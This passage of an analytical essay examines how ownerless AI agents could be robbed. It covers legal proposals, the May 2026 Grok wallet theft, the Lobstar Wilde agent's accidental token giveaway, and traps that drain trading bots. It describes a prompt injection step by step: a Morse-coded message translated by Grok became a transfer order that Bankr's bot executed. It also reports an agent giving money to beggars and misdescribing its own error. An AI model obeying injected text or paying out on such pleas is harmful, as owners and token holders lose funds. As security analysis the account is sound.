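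Whoever captures the agent can usually take its $2,000 too, because controlling the code lets them find the private key or direct the payments. Fagan's rule would therefore legalize much of what a thief now does. He concedes that existing law, including § 1030, forbids hacking the credentials of a cloud account, but notes that lawmakers could change the law to permit the capture of untraceable AI.

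Fagan also suggests that governments or charities subsidize capture attempts when an AI costs more to capture than it is worth. For malicious AI that hides in the cloud, he proposes bounties for whoever first captures or eliminates it. With a 1 percent chance of success, an attempt on the trading agent is worth $18 to an informed thief, who keeps only 90 percent of what he steals. A lawful captor could keep all of it, so an attempt would be worth $20. If the agent were malicious and the government offered a $10,000 bounty, a lawful attempt would be worth $120.

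The change in the law might matter more than the extra $2. It would let security companies, which have skilled staff and don't steal, compete openly with criminals. A lawful captor would also have a reason to keep the trading agent running, since it would earn its whole balance again in 400 days. The agent would then have an owner who could report a theft. If Fagan's system worked well, lawful capture would leave fewer unowned agents to rob.

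A captor can't easily tell an ownerless agent from one whose owner is just quiet. Fagan notes that a captor whose wild animal escapes still owns it only if he gets it back fairly soon. He thinks a similar rule would probably apply to an AI that is hard to trace and takes time to recover. Under such a rule, a dead owner's heirs might lose the agent before they had finished sorting through his papers.

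Fagan's argument about incentives also depends on creators not expecting to lose their agents. In his example, an AI is worth $100 and costs $91 to build. A creator who expects a 10 percent chance of losing it values it at $90 and doesn't build it. Fagan assumes that careless creators put the chance at roughly zero. That assumption seems less plausible once companies are publicly hunting for agents to capture.

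### Feral agents

Hu and Fangting compare agents without owners to feral animals, which people once domesticated but no longer control. Existing wildlife law lets people become owners of wild animals by capturing them, and makes the owners of domestic animals responsible for the harm those animals do. Hu and Fangting expect a similar rule to produce markets for capturing agents, in which whoever gives an ownerless agent new funds or replaces its keys becomes its new owner.

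Some agents would be very hard to capture this way. Hu and Fangting describe secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own keys, so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. Fagan's captor could not get decrypted access to such an agent. A thief might still use a prompt injection to get it to sign a transfer, so its money would be easier to take than the agent itself. It is unclear whether Fagan's rule would make taking the money lawful.

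In Hu and Fangting's imaginary standard for inheriting agents, a dead owner's agent goes to a designated heir. If no heir claims it, a community vote chooses a new owner, and if too few people vote, it passes to a shared commons. Hu and Fangting also devise attacks on this system. In one, criminals buy false statements that a living woman is dead, and the inheritance program gives her agents to someone else before she finds out. In another, an agent uses false papers to invent a human heir and inherits itself.

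Some feral agents would do too much harm to leave alone, but people couldn't cull them like feral pigs, because nobody can delete a program from a blockchain designed to prevent deletion. Hu and Fangting expect people to quarantine such an agent instead. Websites would stop listing it, data services would refuse to supply it, and stablecoin issuers would freeze its tokens. Quarantine would make the agent less attractive to thieves, who can't spend frozen tokens, but would also prevent the agent from spending them.

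They also suggest that some people would want to protect feral agents, as Americans protect wild mustangs. US law makes it a crime to capture a protected mustang without permission, although no private person owns it. A similar law for agents would let the authorities punish a thief without finding an owner. It would protect an ownerless agent's money more than the other ideas in this comparison would, but it is probably the least likely to pass.

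### Ships and outlaws

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on cases where an agent causes harm and nobody can find an owner. They doubt that requiring every agent to have an owner would be enough. Owners die or hide behind shell companies, and an owner who can be found may argue that he couldn't foresee what the agent did.

Under existing maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. If the owners don't appear and pay, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues use this law as a model and suggest that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software to satisfy a judgment.

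On one view, legal personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can grant separately. An agent could have a duty to pay damages without having the right to vote or sue. An agent treated like a ship might therefore be a defendant that couldn't report a theft, but its creditors would have a stake in its money. If the agent that sold fake concert tickets were subject to such a rule, the ticket buyers could ask a court to seize its funds, and they would have good reason to pursue a thief who took the money first.

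Leibo and colleagues also suggest that a registry could treat an agent that broke the rules much as medieval courts treated an outlaw, whom other people could punish without breaking the law. The registry would revoke the agent's registration, and the system could encourage others to seize the agent's assets without liability. Unlike Fagan's rule, this one would require a decision that the agent had done something wrong. Fagan's rule would leave the dead man's trading agent open to capture, but the agent would not be an outlaw because it has harmed nobody.

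### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha and colleagues would try to prevent unowned agents from doing business at all. In their proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a public registry ties each agent to an identified person or company. Before a registered agent does anything with legal consequences, software on both sides checks its authority. The software refuses any agent without a valid registration, so that agent can't buy computing power, take payments or obtain data from anyone who uses the system.

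No country has enacted AULA. The nearest existing rule that Blycha and colleagues describe is the EU AI Act's requirement that providers register certain high-risk AI systems. Blycha and colleagues think it probably doesn't cover most agents. A company could still adopt the policy on its own by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, Blycha and colleagues report.

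Being unregistered would at first reduce an agent's income rather than expose it to more theft. But if enough businesses refused to deal with it, it would have to trade mainly with those that didn't check registration, and thieves would probably be overrepresented among them. A registered agent would be better protected because somebody could complain on its behalf. If the dead man had registered his trading agent, the record could have led his heirs to it. Blycha and colleagues want agents registered when they are created, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorized its earlier acts.

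## The Grok-linked wallet emptied in May 2026

Grok is a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, so it would be an easy agent to register. But for more than a year, Grok had a cryptocurrency wallet that no person seemed to look after. On May 4, 2026, a thief took tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from the wallet.

### How a chatbot came by a wallet

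The wallet came from Bankr, a trading service whose bot reads posts on X. Anyone can tag the bot and tell it in ordinary language to buy, send or create tokens. According to *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a case study by Privy, which supplies the wallets, a user's first contact with the bot creates a wallet linked to that user's X account. Grok got its wallet in the same way.

*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user asked Grok to name a token on March 7, 2025. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankr create it. Within three days, DRB had a market value of $38 million. The creator of such a token earns a share of its trading fees, and the system treated Grok as the creator. A week after the launch, Peaster put the fees in Grok's wallet at more than $600,000. Grok received some of its fees in DRB, according to BlockTempo, which is probably why the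 wallet later held billions of the tokens.

After the 2026 theft, Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that neither Bankr nor xAI staff do (CryptoSlate, *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*). Bankr also said that it holds no keys (BeInCrypto, *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*).

Bankr had more power over the wallet than the statement suggests. Without that power, the wallet would be a very close match for an unowned agent's. Bankr may hold no keys, but it decides which orders its bot carries out. Privy describes wallets that run on a server, with Bankr's bot authorized to make transactions for the user. In Privy's *Bankr Twitter bot guide*, which teaches developers to build a similar service, the bot's own server creates each wallet and sends its payments.

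xAI presumably had power over the wallet too, since it could log in to Grok's X account and tell Bankr to send the money anywhere. The developer's remark probably means that nobody at xAI had taken charge of the wallet. In March 2025 Peaster called it an open question whether the X team would respond to the earnings at all.

So the wallet probably had an owner who ignored it. This makes it similar to the dead man's trading agent, which his heirs don't know exists. But Grok didn't depend on the money in the wallet, because xAI pays for its computing. Grok kept running after the theft, whereas a similar theft would have made the trading agent miss its next server bill.

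### The theft

The thief first needed the wallet to have wider permissions. Members of the Bankr Club, a program for heavy users, hold an NFT, a unique blockchain token that serves as a membership card. A wallet without one had limited ability to make transfers, according to MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a repost of a news article. Most accounts say that the thief sent Grok's wallet a membership NFT as a gift. CryptoSlate reports only that he identified one in the wallet beforehand, and doubts that the NFT fully explains the theft. Anyone can send a token to any wallet, so if the gift story is right, the thief upgraded his victim's account without the victim's agreement.

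He then posted a disguised message on X, reportedly in Morse code, and asked Grok to translate it. Grok posted the translation as a reply, which tagged Bankr's bot and contained an instruction to send tokens. The bot treated this as an order from the wallet's rightful user and sent 3 billion DRB to the thief's address. The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X account disappeared within minutes.

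Grok translated a message, as it does all day, and Bankr's bot followed the translation as an instruction because it was built to obey Grok's account. The bot couldn't tell Grok's own instructions from text Grok was only repeating, so the theft happened without anyone stealing a key or breaking into a server.

The reports disagree about the message. Emily John writes in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that nobody captured the exact text before the thief deleted it. MEXC prints a rough version, but it came from Grok's answers to questions afterwards. CryptoSlate could not check the deleted post. The broad sequence of events is fairly certain because the public ledger records the transfer, but the details of the disguise are less certain.

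The value of the 3 billion tokens is also uncertain. BeInCrypto uses $150,000 in its headline and nearly $174,000 in its text, while CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000 and MEXC says about $200,000. MEXC adds that DRB trades on extremely thin volumes and that its price crashed after the theft before returning to its usual level. Selling 3 billion tokens quickly in such a market pushes the price down, so the thief probably received less than any of these figures.

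### An earlier theft and a lost safeguard

The wallet had already lost money by the same route on March 7, 2025, the day DRB launched, when a user persuaded Grok to send away about 4 ether in trading fees, then worth a little under $10,000. According to 0xDeployer's post from that day, reproduced by BlockTempo, anyone could claim the fees on Grok's behalf, and the system would then pay them into Grok's wallet. Somebody had done this before Grok gave the money away. A thief could therefore have fees paid into the wallet and then persuade Grok to send them out.

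Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok. This also stopped Grok from launching tokens through the bot, after it had inspired 17, according to The Block's March 2025 report, *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree*. The fix was crude, but the next reported theft came almost fourteen months later, after Bankr had rewritten the bot and left out the block on Grok. CryptoSlate reports that 0xDeployer admitted the omission. The reports don't date the rewrite, so it is unclear whether a thief noticed the gap within hours or only after months.

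An attentive owner might have tested the new version or moved the money somewhere safer, but nobody did this for Grok. Bankr has since restored a stricter block. It also offers optional settings that restrict who can give orders and stop its bot from acting on replies on X, but these protect a wallet only if someone turns them on. An unowned agent could turn them on itself, but if it can also turn them off, a prompt injection might cause it to do so.

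*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the theft to illustrate a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Someone registers a spending cap or a list of approved recipients in advance, and a program checks each recorded payment against it. A transfer of 3 billion tokens to a stranger would break the rule however the thief worded the message. The check helps an unowned agent only if someone set the limits before the owner disappeared, or if the agent can commit itself to limits it can't easily loosen.

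The thief could find the wallet easily because, as John notes, a public website for reading the ledger labeled it as Grok's. The theft is good evidence that a famous AI wallet attracts thieves, but it doesn't help answer the harder question of whether a thief could recognize an obscure agent by its behavior. We also can't tell from two successful thefts how many attempts failed, and experiments on agents can measure that better.

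### How most of the money came back

0xDeployer said that the taker had returned 80 percent of the funds and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20 percent with the DRB community. Some reports described the part the taker kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward that companies pay people for finding and reporting security flaws.

The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the episode outright theft. It said the man offered to return 80 percent only after the community had obtained his personal details. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* gives the same order of events, though it may rely on the same people.

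The Task Force's account fits his behavior better. Someone hoping for a bug bounty would normally report the flaw, and would have little reason to sell the tokens and abandon his X account. He also kept 20 percent, twice the share that DL News describes as the usual offer for returning stolen cryptocurrency.

Even the 80 percent figure is uncertain. MEXC reported on the day of the theft that all the funds had returned to Grok's wallet, as ether and USDC. Its source may have seen one large payment and assumed it was the full amount. The thief had already sold the DRB, so the figure could also mean 80 percent of either the tokens' original value or what he got for them. If he sold $174,000 worth of tokens for $120,000, for example, 80 percent of the proceeds would be $96,000, or 55 percent of the original value.

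Grok's wallet got back a far larger share of its stolen funds than most human victims of cryptocurrency theft do. According to Global Ledger, victims recovered about 11 percent of stolen value in the first half of 2026. The news reports mention no police investigation, court order or complaint from xAI. Grok took no part in the recovery beyond confirming the theft on X and remarking that AI agents need tighter safeguards. The thief seems to have paid the money back because private individuals found out who he was.

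### Why token holders helped

Coinranking's *What is DebtReliefBot (DRB)?* reports that DRB has more than 130,000 holders and no traditional founding team. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB holders among those harmed. The stolen tokens did not belong to them, but when a thief sells 3 billion tokens in a thin market, the price drops for a while and every holder's tokens are worth less.

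For most holders the harm was trivial. A loss of $174,000 split equally among all holders would be about $1.34 each. A few large holders had more reason to act. Someone with $50,000 in DRB would lose $2,500 if the price fell 5 percent, which might justify spending a few evenings investigating. But the price soon recovered, so money may not have been the only motive. DRB's appeal depends heavily on the story of a chatbot that launched a token, and people who cared about that story may have been angry.

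Token holders are also unreliable guardians, because they care about the agent's balance mainly as it affects the token's price. In March 2025 0xDeployer recommended "buy-and-burns", which would use Grok's fees to buy tokens and destroy them. That would tend to raise the price of everyone else's tokens while using up Grok's money. When 20 percent of the stolen funds was still missing, he proposed to discuss it with the community. In effect, he treated the holders as entitled to decide whether a thief could keep part of Grok's money. They might have let the thief keep it if that had ended the bad publicity.

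The community was probably also lucky that the thief wasn't more careful. The reports don't explain how it identified him, but his wallet had a readable name that closely resembled his X username. If he had used a new, nameless wallet and a disposable X account, the community might have had nobody to contact.

The dead man's trading agent has no such community. Nobody holds a token that would fall in price if the agent's $2,000 were stolen, so the agent would have to investigate the theft itself. A capable agent could link a readable wallet name to a social media account as well as a person could, and it could write to the thief without revealing that it was a program. But if the thief ignored a threat to go to the police, the agent would have trouble carrying it out.

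An agent could try to gain protectors by issuing its own token, since buyers would have a reason to care if someone robbed the agent. Documentation from Base, the network where the theft took place, advertises Bankr wallets that let AI agents launch tokens and use the trading fees to pay for their computing. But a popular token also makes it easier for thieves to find money, and Grok's wallet lost its first fees within a day of the launch.

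This kind of protection may not deter thieves either. If the man sold the tokens for $174,000 and returned 80 percent, he kept about $35,000. Even if a thief expected the community to identify him every time and settle on the same terms, an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success would be worth about $350 to him. Posting a message on X costs almost nothing, so he would probably try again. He might not if he expected to be prosecuted, or to lose a legitimate career once people knew his name.

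### Fourteen wallets with customers behind them

Later in May, an attacker got into 14 wallets belonging to Bankr users. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the affected users in full. Bankr also told them to stop using the compromised addresses and create new wallets on clean devices. Like the transfer from Grok's wallet, these transfers were final. When one user asked about missing funds, Bankr's AI agent replied that the balances were at zero and that nobody could reverse a confirmed transaction.

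Bankr promised these users their money back, while in Grok's case it reported what the thief had returned and left the rest for discussion. This may be partly because Bankr attributed the earlier theft to Grok, which had issued the instruction, although Bankr's own missing safeguard was also to blame. Another likely reason is that the 14 wallets belonged to customers, who could complain in public, hire a lawyer or take their business elsewhere. Bankr risked losing them if it didn't compensate them, a risk it didn't face with Grok.

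An unowned agent among those 14 users might still have received a refund. Bankr links wallets to X accounts, so it could send each refund to a new wallet for the same account without asking whether a person runs the account. The agent would then benefit from a promise Bankr made to retain its human customers. If Bankr asked for identification first, or if the agent were the only victim, the agent would be much less likely to get a refund.

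## Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave its wallet away

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent on X, gave tokens to a stranger who had simply asked it for money. The tokens had a higher paper value than those stolen from Grok's wallet ten weeks later, when the thief had to disguise an order as a request for translation. Lobstar Wilde had an attentive owner, so it is not a close match for an unowned agent. But an unowned agent could easily make the same mistake, and the owner's account shows how much work he had to do to keep his agent running.

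### A habit of giving money to beggars

Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built the agent and wrote about it in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run continuously and operate other software. For weeks the agent could talk only to him and had no money. Then he gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain.

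In the essay, Pash says he told the agent to be itself and have fun. But according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wrote in his launch post on February 20, 2026 that he had told the agent to make no mistakes, and that it would document its progress toward becoming a millionaire.

The agent had thousands of followers within hours. Without asking, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5 percent of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of the trading fees. Like Grok, the agent now had an income that its maker hadn't arranged.

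The agent also read books, including Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which Pash describes as being about how people must squander excess wealth. Afterwards it began giving money to people who begged in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to the beggar and repost the plea with a mocking comment. The fee on a $300 purchase is a few dollars at most, so the habit could pay for itself only if the spectacle attracted other traders, which Pash thought it did.

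### The crash and the transfer

On Sunday, February 22, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. The cause was a flaw in how it kept its memories.

OpenClaw sends the model the current conversation along with some files saved on disk. When the conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to a file, then summarizes the older part. Lobstar Wilde's conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, which the model's provider didn't allow, so the provider rejected every request that included the conversation. Summarizing also required a request to the model, so that failed too, and the agent never got the prompt to save its notes.

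Pash started a new conversation and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. Within minutes it was behaving as before. It had learned from the transcripts that it bought tokens and sent them to beggars, but missed that it already owned about 52 million tokens, a fact it had never saved to a file.

An X user called Treasure David then told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance. It mistook its entire balance of 52 million tokens for the tokens it had just bought and sent him all of them. HodlFM reports that the agent transferred 52.4 million tokens at 4:32 pm UTC.

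The agent could have noticed the error. At HodlFM's valuation, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, and the balance was nearly 1,500 times that amount. The agent didn't need to remember its earlier holding, because anyone could look it up on the public ledger. It could have checked its balance before the purchase as well as after.

The agent's explanation was also wrong. Noelle (2026), in *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, quotes its post as saying it had tried to send a beggar "four dollars", but 4 SOL was worth about 80 times that. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* argues that an agent's own account is not enough evidence to decide an insurance claim. That argument is mainly about agents that tamper with their records, but an honest mistake could also mislead an insurer.

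### Paper value and cash

Pash values the lost tokens at about $450,000 and HodlFM at $441,788. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, says they were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. ForkLog also gives the $250,000 figure. SolanaFloor reports that Treasure David sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes, for around $40,000.

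Tokens like LOBSTAR mostly trade through pools. A pool is a program that holds a stock of tokens and a stock of money, and sets the price by the ratio between them. In a common design, the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, someone who sells s tokens receives, before fees:

payout = y × s / (x + s)

However many tokens he sells, the payout is always less than y. If Treasure David sold 52.4 million tokens with a paper value of $441,788 and received $40,000, a single pool of this kind would have held about $44,000. With the $250,000 valuation, the figure is about $48,000. The real market was more complicated, because several pools may have been involved and other people were trading at the same time. But a thief who had stolen the same tokens and sold them as quickly would have faced the same limit. An agent's published balance can therefore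 be ten times what a thief would gain.

The agent's loss is also closer to $40,000 than to $450,000, since it couldn't have sold the tokens quickly for much more than $40,000. It might have done better by selling them slowly over the following days, when their paper value reached almost $550,000. If it had kept them, they would have been worth about $17,000 at the June price on CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* page and about $2,000 at the November price in Solana Compass' *Lobstar (Lobstar) Coin Price*.

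### Asking costs nothing

The agent told everyone that it was an AI with money, and strangers could see from its public gifts what to ask for. Treasure David didn't need to find a flaw in its software or recognize it from its trading patterns. Replies on X are free, so if one plea in a hundred earned a $300 gift, each plea would be worth $3 on average. One person with several accounts could send a great many and have an AI write the sob stories.

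Pash describes a timeline full of users begging the agent for money and calling it king. Later that Sunday the agent offered strangers $500 each for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It disqualified three people who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images and Google search results. Pash doesn't say whether the agent accepted other fakes.

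It's hard to call what Treasure David did theft. Nobody tricked the agent into sending 1,500 times too much, and although Pash thinks Treasure David made his story up, the story may not have mattered. Noelle suggests that the story moved the agent, but that doesn't fit the agent's reply, quoted by HodlFM: "If he died tomorrow I would laugh." The agent gave money away for its own amusement and might have paid for a different story just as readily.

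An owner may have a claim even when there is no crime. In many legal systems, someone who pays too much by mistake can demand the excess back. Pash's essay doesn't mention any attempt to do this.

Noelle, whose article also advertises a control panel for agents, blames the lack of a hard limit on transaction size. A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped this transfer, but people could still have begged for smaller amounts. Ten successful beggars a day, at $300 each, would use up Pash's $50,000 in about 17 days, unless fees replaced the money. An agent that gives money to beggars also needs a daily limit, unless it can be made to stop giving.

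### Whether it was staged

SolanaFloor reports that traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt. There was a motive for one, since the wallet earned fees whenever people traded LOBSTAR and the story brought in traders. CoinMarketCap dates the token's highest price to February 23, the day after the transfer. The request was also absurd, and the main source for what went wrong inside the agent is Pash, whose wallet profited from the attention.

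But the ledger records the transfer, and the recipient sold the tokens within minutes. A stunt could have used a friend who would keep the tokens or return them. Pash's explanation is also specific and somewhat embarrassing, since he admits to an oversight and to running an outdated version of OpenClaw.

A more cynical theory is that the recipient was an accomplice and the accident was staged to cash in the tokens without angering other holders. Anyone can test this by following the $40,000 through the ledger. SolanaFloor checked the ledger to time the sale and reports no link to Pash. The error was probably genuine. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also describes it as a malfunction, but the entry is an AI-written summary and does not independently confirm this.

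Noelle thinks it doesn't matter whether the event was staged, because agents can fail this way regardless. That's fair as advice to developers, but whether it was staged matters more for estimating how fast agents lose money, because a staged transfer is no evidence that agents make such errors by themselves. Even if the transfer was staged, the earlier gifts would still show that strangers could get money by asking.

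### Fees after the loss

Pash writes that people called the agent an idiot, and that every insult led to more trading and more fees. Within an hour the token's total market value had passed its earlier level. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, compared with $50,000 three days before.

Nobody reports the balance just before the transfer, so it is unclear how much of the $250,000 gain came afterwards. If even a sixth of it did, the agent earned back roughly what the lost tokens had sold for. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours. If the whole gain came from fees on that trading, the wallet received about 0.6 percent of each trade. The true rate may have been lower, because some of the gain could have come from earlier fees or the agent's own trading.

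The attention didn't last. Bitquery's *Lobstar Token on Solana* shows about $456,000 of daily trading across all pairs in early May. It also gives a total of nearly $3 million, but that seems to count many trades twice, once at the exchange and once at the service that routed them there. The last column below assumes the wallet kept receiving 0.6 percent.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Token's market value | Traded in a day | Estimated daily fees |
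|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | SolanaFloor | $13 million | $42 million | $252,000 |
| Early May | Bitquery | $1.77 million | $456,000 | $2,700 |
| June | CoinMarketCap | $323,000 | $56,600 | $340 |
| November | Solana Compass | $39,000 | $102 | $0.61 |

By November, the fees would not have covered the $3 a day that the dead man's trading agent pays for its server. An agent that had saved its February income could run on it for years, but a thief could steal the savings.

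Other agents can't count on earning back their losses this way. People traded LOBSTAR because the accident was funny and new, and a second accident would probably attract less interest. The trading agent has no token, so even a famous theft would bring it no fees. If a thief quietly emptied a hundred obscure wallets, the thefts wouldn't attract the attention that leads people to trade.

### If Pash had not been there

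Without Pash, the agent would have stayed silent. It couldn't diagnose the fault, because the provider rejected each request before the model could process it. Pash noticed the silence, read the error message, tried the standard fix and started a new conversation. After the transfer he suspected a prompt injection, investigated, and traced the mistake to the lost memory. He points out that someone who didn't understand the software would have struggled to do this.

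But his restart also made the mistake possible. If he had left the agent off, the fees would have kept arriving in its wallet, and it couldn't have given anything away. A stopped agent doesn't read its replies, so begging and prompt injection don't work on it, and a thief would have to find the private key to take its money.

The same fault could destroy the trading agent before any thief found it. The agent would stop earning its net income of $5 a day and stop paying for its server. The hosting company would eventually close the account and probably erase the disk. If the disk held the only copy of the private key, the $2,000 would stay on the ledger, but nobody, including thieves, could ever spend it.

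The dead man could have installed a separate program to restart the agent whenever it went silent. A simple version would have ended Lobstar Wilde's six-hour silence sooner, but it would have wiped the conversation and left the agent open to the same error. A better version would make the agent record its balances in a file and check them against the ledger before each payment. Pash could add such a rule after seeing what went wrong, but an unowned agent would have to work it out for itself, after a loss that it might not recognize as a mistake.

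Updates are a similar problem. Pash believes a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the crash, and he could install it whenever he liked. An unowned agent would have to find and install its own updates, and a thief could offer it a fake one.

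## Trading bots recognised by their behaviour and robbed

Lobstar Wilde said on X that it was an AI with money, but an agent that doesn't announce itself can still be recognised by how it trades. The best evidence comes from sandwich bots, trading programs that people have lured into traps since at least 2021. Unlike an unowned AI agent, these bots follow fixed rules instead of consulting a language model, and the ones in the best-documented cases had owners. But they trade without supervision and hold real money, and strangers have taken millions of dollars from them by predicting what they would do.

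### How a sandwich bot makes money

An order to buy a token on the Ethereum blockchain usually sits in a public queue for a few seconds before the network processes it. A sandwich bot watches the queue for large purchases. When it finds one, it buys the same token first, which raises the price, and sells as soon as the other purchase has raised the price further.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and keeps the product of the two constant, as in the earlier estimate for LOBSTAR. A buyer orders $2,000 worth of tokens. If nobody interfered, she would get 19.61 tokens. With a bot in the queue, the trades go like this, ignoring fees:

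1. The bot spends $2,000 and gets 19.61 tokens.
2. The buyer's $2,000 now gets her only 18.85 tokens.
3. The bot sells its 19.61 tokens for $2,078.

The bot has made $78, and the buyer has about 4 percent fewer tokens than she expected.

A buyer can limit her loss by setting a minimum number of tokens she will accept. If she allows for a 4 percent shortfall, the bot can spend about $2,080 before her order fails, and a bot that always takes as much as it can will spend that amount. Anyone who can see the pool and the order can work this out in advance, so someone who posts a fake order can choose roughly how much the bot will spend, and on which token.

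The bots are also easy to find. The public ledger shows the same account repeatedly buying just before other people's purchases and selling just after them, which no human could do by hand.

### The Salmonella token

In March 2021 a trader named Nathan Worsley used this predictability against the bots, as CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021) describes. He saw from the ledger that most sandwich trading at the time came from Ethermine, a mining pool (a group of computer operators who processed Ethereum transactions and shared the rewards). Ethermine had announced its trading strategy that week.

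Worsley created two tokens, Salmonella and Listeria. Salmonella worked normally when he traded it, but anyone else who bought it received only 10 percent of the tokens due, while the token recorded a transfer of the full amount. He set up a pool for the token and posted his own purchases as bait. He offered low fees so that the orders would stay in the queue for a while, and accepted a large shortfall so that they would look profitable to a bot.

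In the example above, a bot that spent $2,000 on such a token would receive 1.96 tokens instead of 19.61. Its order to sell 19.61 tokens would fail, and its $2,000 would stay in the trapper's pool.

Ethermine's bots lost more than 68 ether within a few hours and another 35 a few hours later. CoinDesk puts Worsley's total profit at 130 ether, then worth about $250,000. Worsley had studied only Ethermine's bots, but he discovered that he had also emptied the accounts of about 17 other sandwich bots, which had reacted to the bait in the same way, for much smaller sums. An attacker using this kind of bait doesn't have to identify victims in advance, because only programs with the right weakness respond to it.

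The profits fell within days as traders changed their bots to detect poisonous tokens. Nobody would have changed an unowned bot with fixed rules, so it would have kept buying until its money ran out. An agent built on a language model might notice the losses, look up the trick and stop, though Lobstar Wilde's confusion about its own balance is a reason not to count on this.

Worsley explained all this to CoinDesk under his own name and compared it to a game of poker, so he evidently didn't expect to be prosecuted.

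### Twelve seconds in April 2023

By 2023 Ethereum had replaced miners with validators, computers that take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger. Most validators used a program called MEV-Boost, which let them accept ready-made blocks from specialists. The program was supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator had committed to it. Sandwich bots relied on this secrecy, because a validator that read a block early could rearrange it so that a bot made its purchase but not its sale.

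Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a flaw that let them read a block early. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, they set up 16 validators, picked out three traders who operated bots, and then sent bait transactions to learn how those bots traded. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* says the planning took several months.

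When one of their validators was due to add a block, the brothers posted at least eight purchases as lures. According to the indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, the bots then spent about $25 million in stablecoins on thinly traded tokens, to sell them to the brothers at a higher price. But prosecutors alleged that the brothers used a false digital signature to see the block, then replaced their purchases with sales of the same tokens. The attack took about 12 seconds and left the brothers with the stablecoins and the bots with tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

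The brothers may have known about the earlier trap. Inner City Press (2025) reports that Travis Chen, a cooperating witness at their trial, testified about something called Salmonella that came before the 2023 operation. This could have been Worsley's token or a copy of it.

In June 2026 an attacker tricked and robbed the notorious sandwich bot Jaredfromsubway. Torpey (2026), in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*, cites research linking the bot to roughly 70 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum in the year to October 2025. Over several weeks, the attacker created 66 counterfeit tokens, along with fake pools that made trading them look profitable. To make the trades, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to move some of its money. The first trades used up this permission immediately, but later ones left some of it unused. Once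 enough had accumulated, the attacker used it to take the bot's money.

Torpey puts the loss at about $7.5 million, while *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) gives $15 million. Having an owner doesn't protect a predictable program very well, since this bot was robbed even though its operator had a lot of money at stake and five years of public warnings about poisonous tokens.

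### The acquittal

The United States charged the brothers in May 2024, thirteen months after they took the money. The trial began in October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025), the jurors could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026. The brothers asked Clarke to throw out the charges instead, and DL News reports that she refused to schedule a second trial until she had ruled on their request.

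On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* explains that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a lie that matters to the transaction, and Clarke found that prosecutors hadn't proved one. She also noted that the trades weren't made on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited a trading platform called Mango Markets in 2022. The charges against him failed in 2025 for similar reasons.

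Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed another crime that prosecutors didn't charge. She also didn't decide whether the traders could sue to get their money back. Other courts need not follow her ruling.

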